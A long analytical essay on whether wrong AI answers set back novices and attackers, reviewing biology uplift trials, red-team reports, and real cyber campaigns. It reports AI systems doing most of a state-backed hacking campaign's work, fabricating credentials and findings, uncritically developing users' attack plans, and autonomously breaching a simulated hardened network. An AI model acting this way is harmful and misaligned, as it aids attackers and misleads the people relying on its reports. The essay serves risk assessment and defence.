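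On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using models. In one set on molecular biology, the model scored 0.492 and the novices scored 0.253. The novices were evidently losing correct answers somewhere, perhaps by asking poor questions or rejecting good advice. This isn't negative uplift, because novices without a model did even worse. The researchers also claim that plausible but misleading answers often hinder users more than refusals do, by sending them down dead ends, but they give no measured comparison of people who received refusals and people who received misleading answers.

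Gupta and colleagues tested something closer to an attack, although only in writing. They had 527 non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model. The model was advanced and had not yet been released. By the study's rules, which consider both new and revised plans, it provided material uplift only for radiological attacks. For chemical attacks, it improved the practical side of revised plans but not their science. The developer then added safeguards, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift in any domain.

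Good instructions did not guarantee better plans. Experts rated the model's teaching as equal to an expert's in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological cases, but only the radiological plans showed a clear technical improvement. If experts had judged only the instructions, the two domains would have looked equally worrying.

This study also comes closest to showing a statistically significant negative effect. Gupta and colleagues write that in at least one domain, the results for new plans and for revised plans changed significantly in opposite directions, so one of the two must have fallen. They do not say which domain or score was involved, so the fall may not mean that the model made people's plans worse. One of their scores is the chance that security forces would stop the plot, and a fall in that would be good for the attacker.

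Results for revised plans are also hard to interpret. The baseline is each participant's own plan from the day before, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement could be due to extra time. A fall in quality is stronger evidence than a rise, because participants could have matched the baseline by leaving their plans unchanged. If the significant fall was in the quality of revised plans, it would be real evidence that a model can lead people to make their own plans worse, but we can't tell without knowing which score and domain it was in.

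Older planning trials add little because the models they tested are now so old. In 2024, the RAND Corporation published a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the quality of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). One group with a model scored slightly below its control group, but with so few teams that could easily be chance. OpenAI published a study of written planning in the same year.

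### Why paper and laboratory results differ

The difference between the computer tests and the laboratory trial is probably not just chance. Success at growing cells can't be compared directly with accuracy on the tests, because 55% of people grew cells without help, and that rate can't quadruple. Odds ratios avoid this problem. The odds ratio for growing cells was about 1.8, less than half of the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found in the computer tests.

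Part of the reason is that a wrong answer on a written test usually scores zero, the same as a blank one. Someone who would have scored 5% without a model can lose almost nothing by trusting it and could gain a lot. In a laboratory, the same person would use up materials and days on the wrong answer before finding out. Planning trials have a similar limitation. Experts may mark down a plan with a critical failure if they spot it, but the planner never experiences the consequences of carrying it out. Anthropic's trial of written virology protocols also stops before a failure would have these consequences.

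A model's knowledge is also useful at the bench only if a novice can get it out of the model and apply it. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions, in technical language and with the relevant details included. A novice whose cells are dying has to work out which details matter, describe them to the model and judge its answer. Models can look at photographs, but 40% of the model users in the trial never uploaded one. Some of the required skill is manual or visual, which may be why the participants preferred videos to text.

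The people without a model may also catch up more easily in a laboratory than in the tests. Their test scores barely changed over the hours they worked, perhaps because they got no feedback on their mistakes. The novices in the laboratory could see whether their cells were alive, and they had eight weeks to try again. With enough time and feedback, both groups can learn from failure, which would reduce both the benefit of right answers and the harm of wrong ones. A long trial with plenty of feedback will therefore tend to find a small effect in either direction.

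Most of the tests are scored question by question, but a laboratory procedure has to work as a whole, so a novice can score much higher with a model's help and still fail to make the product. Something like this may have happened with the DNA task. Even so, a failed step may not leave the novice worse off than working alone, because without the model he might never have reached that step.

These explanations all suggest that written tests overstate uplift in practical work, at least for novices. They give much less support to the stronger claim that uplift is negative. A model could be far less useful than its test scores imply and still be slightly better than a search engine, which is roughly what the combined estimate by Hong and colleagues suggests.

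The laboratory trial may also understate what models can do. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have since reduced errors in sequence analysis, which is what went wrong in the DNA task. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. A group with more practice using models might have done better.

### How large a trial of harm would have to be

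A trial designed to detect negative uplift would need easier tasks than these trials used. Researchers looking for a benefit favor difficult tasks, because few people can do them unaided and any improvement stands out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Such tasks are unsuitable for detecting harm, because the failure rate is already so high that wrong answers from AI could hardly raise it.

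Suppose a model halves its users' chance of success, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. By a standard calculation, they need about 670 people in each group if 6.6% succeed without the model, as in the core sequence, but only about 50 if 55% succeed, as with growing cells. The laboratory trial was therefore large enough to detect a halving on its easiest core task, where it found the opposite, but far too small to detect one on the whole sequence.

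Success rates alone would still not measure the wasted time and money. The Los Alamos researchers suggest recording the number and type of mistakes that participants make at each stage. Researchers could then compare these records with the models' answers to see which mistakes came from a model, how long they lasted and whether people in the other group made similar ones. They could also give each participant a budget and charge for wrong orders, which would include a cost that Hong and colleagues left out.

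Active Site has planned a follow-up trial for late 2026. Newer models should make the trial a better guide to present danger, but it will help settle the question of negative uplift only if people can do some of the tasks without a model.

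## Who notices that an answer is wrong?

A wrong answer does little damage if the user spots the error before acting on it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubts that the people who most need a model's help can do this. The Economist briefly reports her view in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that people who ask a model about a subject because they don't know it also can't judge the reply, so they will miss critical errors that an expert might catch.

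In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she also discusses tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and can't fully put into words. She explains that biologists rely on what they see and feel to tell whether a step is going well. They may say that their cells look happy but struggle to explain what a happy cell looks like. A novice may therefore fail even with correct instructions, and he can't tell whether the instructions or his own technique caused the failure.

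Specialists can have the same trouble. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported much better measurements of sapphire crystals than Western physicists could achieve, and some in the West thought the Soviets were making them up. The method involved hanging the crystal from a greased thread. Ouagrham-Gormley recounts that a Soviet scientist later visited a British laboratory and revealed that the trick was to use oil from human skin instead of animal grease. Until then, the British scientists had not worked out from their own poor results that the grease was the problem. After the visit, they still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

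One objection to her argument is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Ruth didn't need to know botany to see that her spider plant had no leaflets. A person who can't write a program can still see that it crashes. Her argument is strongest where the user can't see the error on the page or in the result, as in much laboratory work.

Another objection is that people don't divide neatly into experts and novices. Someone may know enough biology to recognise most bad advice and still need help with one unfamiliar technique. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Economist that she was particularly concerned about people with some expertise.

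*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success shows that the need for tacit knowledge does not always stop a determined person. It is weaker evidence about biology, where Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the problem is worst because living organisms react to small differences in handling and surroundings. It also does not answer the first part of her argument, since someone with practical skill can still follow a wrong instruction.

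### What the experts noticed

Before releasing a model, Anthropic asks specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, a practice known as red teaming. More than a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), several of them independently concluded that it is most helpful in the fields the user knows least about. One expert warned that it might seem so partly because people find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field.

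A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this illusion could be. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every subject, and its users assume an answer is right unless they notice an error. A specialist who notices 90% of the errors will think the model is right 64% of the time. Someone from another field who notices 10% of them will think it is right 96% of the time. Some of the extra help is probably real, because a good summary saves more reading for someone new to the subject, but we can't measure how much from users' ratings.

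Experts complained that Mythos Preview stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps, so its tone didn't help users tell which answers to doubt. They also found that it tended to suggest complicated approaches over simpler, more practical ones, and one said that some of its solutions "would actually guarantee failure". An impressively detailed answer could therefore be a sign of trouble, though a novice would be more likely to find the detail reassuring.

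Some of the errors came from the users. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence each had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a biological attack with the model's help. Graders found cases where a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it without questioning it. Such errors are especially hard for users to notice because they believed them before they asked. No plan was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed, and specialists found technical gaps in even the best ones. The participants evidently missed these gaps or couldn't fix them.

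Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model with different safeguards, reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often. Those who did not tended to carry the errors forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, partly because some of its mistakes take significant expertise to catch.

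This supports Ouagrham-Gormley, but the developer's own testers observed it, and there is no count of how many errors each group caught. The testers mostly used a helpful-only version, and Anthropic thinks these problems may be worse in that version than in the one it released. Two chemists rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from zero to four. They may have asked about different things, but a single expert's approval is not a reliable sign that an answer is right.

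Errors from better models do not necessarily set users back less. Joe Torres, who worked on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, told The Economist that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. But if the obvious errors disappear first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot. With the invented numbers used earlier for the break-even point, a user who notices only two in ten errors ends up slightly worse off even with a model that is right 70% of the time.

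### Generalists who kept up with specialists

The best evidence against the recognition argument is an exercise Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

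The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and scored highest for innovation. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group conclude that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a modest advantage because they could spot small technical problems and suggest alternatives. For example, they noticed that the model had not mentioned a trade-off between parts of a plan.

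Five teams are too few to rule out a large difference between specialists and generalists, even though the graders could not tell the two groups apart. If the groups were equally able, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten by chance, so even that result would not have met the usual standard of statistical significance.

The generalists were also far from novices. A microbiologist with a PhD knows what a control experiment is for and which claims need a reference, even in an unfamiliar field. The exercise shows that people can cross from one part of biology to another with a model's help, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that someone without scientific training could do the same. It also can't separate the model's contribution from that of the language-model experts, who may have known how to question the model. If the result depended on their skill,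 an attacker might learn to catch errors without first becoming a biologist.

Nobody carried out the plans. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped all of them equally with brainstorming, but those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13% worse than experts at carrying it out. The work was not laboratory science, but the result suggests that equally good plans do not guarantee equal performance.

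Anthropic also asked its fellows, who have scientific or technical training, to try to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1. The fellows reported that the model objected to weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. This is better than what the graders saw with Mythos Preview, so newer models may be more willing to question a user's premise. But the fellows found that they needed their own knowledge of the subject to ask questions that produced useful answers, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

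### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A user who misses individual errors might still notice that a model is slowing him down overall, and stop using it. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that even experts can fail to notice this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports on 16 software developers working on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

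Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

The developers could read and test the code, and other developers usually reviewed it before it became part of the project. They knew enough to catch errors but still misjudged the tool's effect, probably in part because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A developer who finishes in two hours with AI doesn't find out that he would have finished in an hour and forty minutes without it. An attacker has the same problem, and so did Ruth, unless she happened to see Tom's plant over the fence.

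The slowdown may be out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. It considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much the tools have improved.

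The second trial weakens the case that AI slows experts down, but it doesn't undo the finding that people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When they estimated the value of their work, the median gain was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people put the gain in value at tenfold or more in at least two of their estimates. METR found public examples of work by only two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

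These results also cast some doubt on the red-team ratings, because an expert who says that a model saves meaningful time is making the same kind of judgement that the developers got wrong. Seven of the nine participants who rated the crop exercise said that it would have been impossible without the model, but there was no group without a model to test this. However, the developers misjudged time, which does not show that biologists are equally poor at judging whether an explanation is correct.

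Novices may also learn from experience. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who used the models lost some faith in them over eight weeks of laboratory work. Unlike the developers, they often failed at their tasks, and repeated failure is harder to overlook than a twenty-minute delay.

### Can a novice check the answer another way?

A novice who can't judge an answer can ask the model to criticise it. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles, but readily revised the plans when someone challenged it. If a vague question such as "what is wrong with this plan?" worked as well as an expert's specific objection, the recognition argument would be much weaker, because anyone can ask that question.

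But a model that readily abandons a bad plan may abandon a good one too. Take an invented example in which half of a model's plans are sound and, when challenged, it changes 90% of the flawed plans and 60% of the sound ones. A third of the changed flawed plans become sound, while all of the changed sound plans become flawed. The result then depends on who challenges the model and what that person does with the reply.

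| What the user does | Plans that end up sound |
|---|---|
| Accepts the first plan | 50% |
| Spots nine flawed plans in ten, challenges only those and accepts the revisions | 64% |
| Challenges every plan and accepts every revision | 35% |
| Challenges every plan, discards any that the model changes and asks for a new one | 80% |

The expert in the second row benefits because he leaves good plans alone. The novice in the third row can't tell which plans to challenge, so he spoils more than he repairs. The novice in the last row does much better, despite knowing nothing about the subject, because he treats a change as a warning, not a correction. This works only if the model is more likely to change a flawed plan than a sound one. It also requires each new plan to be independent of the last, but Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design whatever they asked.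 The novice could therefore discard a flawed plan and get it back in different words.

A second model could give a more independent opinion because it did not write the plan, and it might be less likely to flatter the novice if he presented the plan as a stranger's work. But different models' errors overlap, so their agreement is weak evidence, and when they disagree the novice still has to decide which is right.

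A model that checks a plan for faults may also list too many. Suppose it lists ten objections, and only one describes a critical failure. An expert could pick out that one, but a novice might fix the other nine and feel reassured. If he acts on all ten, he may end up with the kind of over-complicated plan that experts criticised Mythos Preview for.

Searching for sources is probably the best check for simple factual errors. A novice can check whether a paper exists and whether a number in the model's answer matches it. In the written biology tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices who already had the most important paper did about as well without a model as with one. But sources can be hard to use without training. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a writer with a PhD in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, an AI system that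 predicts protein structures, and getting lost in the results. Claude could have defined the terms, but a reader can't judge from a definition whether a result is the right one for the job.

A correct protocol may also fail in a different laboratory. Ouagrham-Gormley describes a researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in New York learning a single technique. He mastered it there but could not reproduce his results at home, perhaps because the water was different. Checking a model's answer against the published method would not reveal this kind of problem. A novice who failed for such a reason might even conclude that a correct source was wrong.

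A novice could learn more from someone who has done the work before. Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, and he concluded that it was not so simple. A novice could ask a model the same questions, but he would have to trust its answers, whereas the scientist could draw on his own experience. An attacker also risks detection whenever he shows his plans to someone who could correct them. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that secret weapons programmes often keep their staff apart to avoid detection, which makes it harder for staff to learn from one another.

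## What has happened to real attackers who relied on model output?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model, Claude, write and run programs. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data.

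The model's output also included usernames and passwords that did not work, and public information presented as important discoveries. The attackers had to check every claimed finding, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

### What checking cost the spies

Anthropic gives two examples of how the attackers divided work between the model and a person. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In the other, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. In both examples, the person's work took at most about a seventh of the total time. Anthropic does not estimate how much of this time went into catching false claims, or how much the attackers lost to any they missed.

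An attacker can quickly catch a false password by trying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model reports ten passwords, four of them useless, and that testing each one takes five minutes. After 50 minutes the attacker has six working passwords. If he would have needed a day to find six by himself, he is far ahead, although 40% of the model's output was wrong. The model would set him back only if checking took longer than doing the work by hand, or if the failed logins alerted the victim before he could use the good passwords. Public information that looks like a secret is harder to catch, because no error message appears and somebody has to recognise that the information is public.

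The errors in this campaign therefore probably reduced the model's benefit to the attackers without cancelling it. Nobody ran the same campaign without the model, so there is no controlled comparison to confirm this. Anthropic's argument is mainly about speed. At the campaign's peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic's summary originally said "thousands of requests per second", and the company corrected it the next day.) But a model can also make useless requests very quickly, so speed alone proves little. The attackers' continued use of the model is also weak evidence, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The better evidence is that some of the intrusions succeeded with so little human work.

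Relying on the model did set the attackers back in another way, because running their campaign through Anthropic's service let Anthropic see it. Over ten days, Anthropic banned their accounts and warned the organisations affected. This would have happened even if every password had worked. Attackers who ran a model on their own computers would avoid this exposure.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

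Many security specialists were unimpressed by the report. Reports like this usually include technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other organisations can check their own networks for them. Anthropic published none, and The Stack quotes a specialist who complained that outsiders could verify very little. It also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not a neutral judge either, because Meta released such models.

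In Information Age, Jeremy Kirk of the security company Intel 471 accepts that AI will let attackers work on a larger scale, but says he would like to hear from one of the 30 targets. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of Phobos Group, does not believe attackers can get models to do what nobody else can.

These objections mainly concern how much of the work the model did. If it did half the work instead of 80–90%, uplift would be smaller but not negative. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont comes closest to a stronger claim. Information Age reports that he tried to replicate the attack and found it did not work because of a bug, probably introduced by a language model. However, Anthropic's report contains no code, so it is unclear what he tested.

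Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful and its staff look vigilant. Its admission that Claude invented results is less flattering to the model than the 80–90% figure, so it is perhaps easier to believe.

### An unskilled attacker and 600 firewalls

The spies had money and expertise, so they could recognise many of the model's mistakes. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes an attacker who had neither. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, devices that filter the traffic entering a network, in over 55 countries. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells security products, so it has a reason to publicise threats. But its evidence was unusually direct, because the attacker had left plans, notes and programs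 on a server that anyone could read.

The notes record repeated failures. The AI wrote detailed plans with expected success rates and time estimates. AWS judges its commands technically accurate, but they did not always suit the target. Sometimes the target's owner had already patched the weakness, or that version of the software didn't have it. The attacker could not work out why an attempt had failed or devise another approach, and his AI-written programs failed in unusual situations. He largely failed at anything beyond the simplest methods.

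An instruction can thus be correct in general and still fail in a particular case. A test of only the commands' accuracy would have missed this problem, and so would the attacker if he believed the plan's success rates.

He still broke into 600 devices, because he did not need any particular one. When a target proved difficult, he moved on to an easier one. If an automated attempt takes ten seconds and succeeds once in a thousand times, an attacker would get into almost nine devices a day. Someone who has to break into one specific company, or produce one specific substance, can't make up for failures this way.

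AWS believes a campaign of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. But it does not know what this attacker could have done without AI, and he got in through weak passwords, which criminals exploited long before language models existed, so how much the AI helped him is uncertain. It seems very unlikely that the AI set him back overall, since he probably could not have made many of the failed attempts without it.

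An earlier case supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes an apparently inexperienced criminal group that seems to have used AI to write its tools. The group claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month. Check Point, a security vendor, warns that much of the data the group leaked came from older campaigns, so the group's count may be exaggerated.

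### Broken exploits and a thirty-hour delay

On 3 December 2025, the makers of React, which programmers use to build websites, announced a weakness with the highest possible severity score. People soon called it React2Shell and began to publish exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such a weakness. Baines writes in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* that the first ones were "almost entirely useless" and generated by AI. Baines works for VulnCheck, a company that sorts good exploits from bad for its customers and so benefits if public exploits are poor.

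Davidson (2025), who discovered the weakness described in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, reports that the first real public exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after the announcement. CrowdSec, a security vendor, detected the first attacks within hours of that exploit's release and then recorded nearly 4,000 signs of attack a day.

The useless exploits may have wasted some attackers' time, but there would have been no working public exploit during those 30 hours even if nobody had published a fake. A fake set back only attackers who would otherwise have written a working exploit themselves. Even they could soon copy someone else's, so they probably lost about a day.

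By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits and blocked 127. Someone who picked from these at random would try one bad exploit, on average, before finding a good one. They could improve their chances by choosing exploits other programmers had marked as useful. These figures are only a rough guide to the quality of AI output, because some people write broken exploits without AI and some of the approved programs only check whether a website is vulnerable. Trend Micro, another vendor, counted nearly 145 exploits of varying quality and also saw criminals using the weakness in several campaigns.

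The false exploits also misled defenders. Miggo, which sells software protection, reports that AI output and untested exploits led security teams into "plausible but wrong" theories about the weakness. A team that guards against the wrong thing may leave its website open to a working attack, so a false exploit that delays one attacker could give another more time.

Attackers can also test programs before using them on a victim. If a program fails on a practice system, they lose little and no victim sees it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that some are experimenting with AI tools alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their programs more reliable. One North Korean group sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known weaknesses and check exploits for them. Another attacker built a malicious phone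 app that sends a model instructions meant to prevent hallucinations.

Google also found an exploit for a previously unknown weakness, and believes it is the first of its kind that criminals developed with AI. One sign of AI use was a hallucinated severity score in the program's explanatory notes, which did not affect what the program did. The criminals had planned a mass attack, which Google thinks it may have prevented by finding the exploit first. Google also has an interest in such claims, because it develops AI models and sells security services. Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported in an earlier edition, from February, that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

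### Ransomware that can't return the files

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) found a version that irreparably damages every file larger than 128 kilobytes, including most documents and databases a company would care about. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports a similar fault in another program. In both cases, the software loses information needed to undo the locking, so the criminals can't restore the files even if the victim pays.

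The fault harms victims first, and may not harm the criminals until word gets out, because a victim who does not know about it may still pay. VECT's ransom note offers to unlock up to four small files as proof. The program can restore small files, so this demonstration would probably work and give the victim the same false confidence that a plausible answer gives a novice.

Victims have less reason to pay once they learn that paying won't recover their files. Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, has told victims of Sicarii not to pay. VECT's operators can no longer credibly offer to return files, but they still have some leverage because they also threaten to publish stolen data. The error makes every later attack less valuable to criminals who want money, though it may not be a failure for someone who wants to destroy a company's records. In April 2026, VECT's website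 listed only two victims, but the group had offered its software to every member of a large criminal forum. Check Point warns that the group could correct the error in a later version.

Nobody has confirmed that a model wrote either program. Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that Sicarii's developers may have used AI tools, and says only that these tools could have contributed to the error. Check Point noticed that VECT avoids attacking computers in Ukraine, a practice most ransomware groups dropped in 2022. It suggests that either a model reproduced the outdated practice from its training text or the group reused old code. Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* mentions both possibilities in its headline but makes a firmer claim than Check Point, calling the code "likely partly vibe coded", meaning written by AI from a casual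 description.

A serious bug is not by itself evidence that AI wrote the code. Trend Micro's *Bug in Ryuk Ransomware's Decryptor Can Lead to Loss of Data* describes a faulty unlocking tool that criminals gave to paying victims in 2019, years before ChatGPT. Even proof that a model wrote VECT would not establish negative uplift. Without the model, VECT's developers might have had no ransomware, and a faulty program could still have earned them money from their first victims.

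### Explosives and poisons

Wrong chemical advice can injure people. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe an example in a 2025 medical case report. A man trying to improve his health by cutting ordinary salt from his diet consulted ChatGPT, replaced the salt with a bromide compound for three months and was hospitalised with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so the exact advice is unknown. He was not an attacker, but the case shows that someone can follow harmful chemical advice for months before realising anything is wrong.

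Police in Las Vegas said that the soldier who caused an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. US prosecutors said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Any errors in the answers did not prevent either explosion. It is not clear from the men's questions whether an error delayed either of them or weakened his device. The Palm Springs bomber died in the blast, but he may have intended to, so his death is not evidence that a chatbot gave him bad advice.

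A model's help with physical attacks is also hard to judge from its answers. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, describes tests by his employer Alice, which sells AI safety services. Specialists with PhDs in chemistry and biology judged some of the models' answers both highly dangerous and usable. Klempner argues that models can help lone attackers most after a failed attempt, because a model may be able to explain what went wrong, which a manual can't do.

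An attacker who follows bad advice and fails might describe the failure to the model and recover, which would reverse the usual argument about wrong answers. But nobody in these tests carried out the instructions, so Alice could not observe whether the model would have diagnosed a failure correctly. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, many participants had failures they could describe, and the models' advice still did not clearly increase the number who finished the core tasks.

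### Twelve attacks out of twelve

One important part of the cyber evidence from 2025 is already out of date. When Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, it considered the model's invented results an obstacle to attacks without human supervision. A year later, two models completed a difficult simulated attack with no human help.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on complete simulated networks. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, one of its earlier exercises, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*. That exercise uses a small, weakly defended network with a deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's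 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail sometimes, but a model with a success rate below about 78% under the same conditions would succeed in all 12 attempts less than 5% of the time.

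Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour is more relevant to negative uplift than the scores are. The models presumably made mistakes, but they could find many of them without a person checking their work. To succeed, a model had to submit the correct password data for a particular administrator, so an invented result would not have counted.

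If each attempt cost $168 and only one in ten worked against a real network, a success would cost about $1,700 on average. An attacker could afford many failures, as long as nobody noticed them.

This last condition matters a great deal. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, so a failed attempt used computing time but carried little risk of exposure. In a real network, a failed attempt could alert someone. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network lacked some common Windows protections. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

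AISI's test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, including a novice. But it weakens any general claim, based on the 2025 campaign, that hallucinations force attackers to check every step themselves. The model can now do much of this checking for tasks done entirely on a computer, though not for laboratory work.

### The attackers who gave up

Suppose 200 equally skilled people each try to break into a company, and half of them use a model. Of the people without a model, 20 succeed, compared with 15 of those with one. The other 85 model users struggle with broken code and give up. The model has reduced its users' chances by a quarter. But investigators see only the break-ins, and in 15 of them they find that the attacker relied heavily on a model. Each of their reports will be accurate, but together they will make AI look like a great help to attackers.

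The cases in this section all involve people who got far enough for somebody to notice. People who gave up rarely appear in any record, because they have no victim and usually no reason to tell anyone. Because of this selection problem, the cases can't rule out that wrong answers stopped many others.

The problem could be large if people give up easily. Klempner claims that each time the effort required for an attack doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. Under this rule, the number who persist is inversely proportional to the effort. If wrong answers increased the effort by half, a third of the attackers would drop out. If a model halved the effort, twice as many would persist. The rule is hard to verify because most people who drop out leave no trace.

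Successful attacks that go unreported bias the record in the opposite direction. AWS could read the firewall attacker's notes because he was careless with his server, and Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. A careful attacker who runs a model on his own computer may never appear in either company's reports. If careful attackers are also better at catching errors, wrong output will seem to cause trouble more often in the published cases than it does overall.

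Investigators add to this second bias because they often recognise AI by its mistakes. The Stack reports that Volexity, a security company, inferred that a hacking group used language models partly from the group's "nonsensical decisions". Signs such as extensive comments and an unused function led IBM to judge that a model had written one malicious program. Good AI-written code with these signs removed could easily pass for human work. A collection of known AI attacks may therefore contain too many bad programs, as well as too few people who gave up.

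Klempner notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, failed frequently despite having resources and strong motivation. Investigators had a reason to reconstruct those failures because the cult went on to kill people. If it had given up earlier, few outsiders might have learned that it had tried.

AI developers could reduce the problem by searching the conversations they already hold for people who asked for help with an attack, reported that the advice had not worked and then stopped asking. They would still need to read these records carefully, since a user who stopped asking may have given up, switched to another model or got the attack to work.

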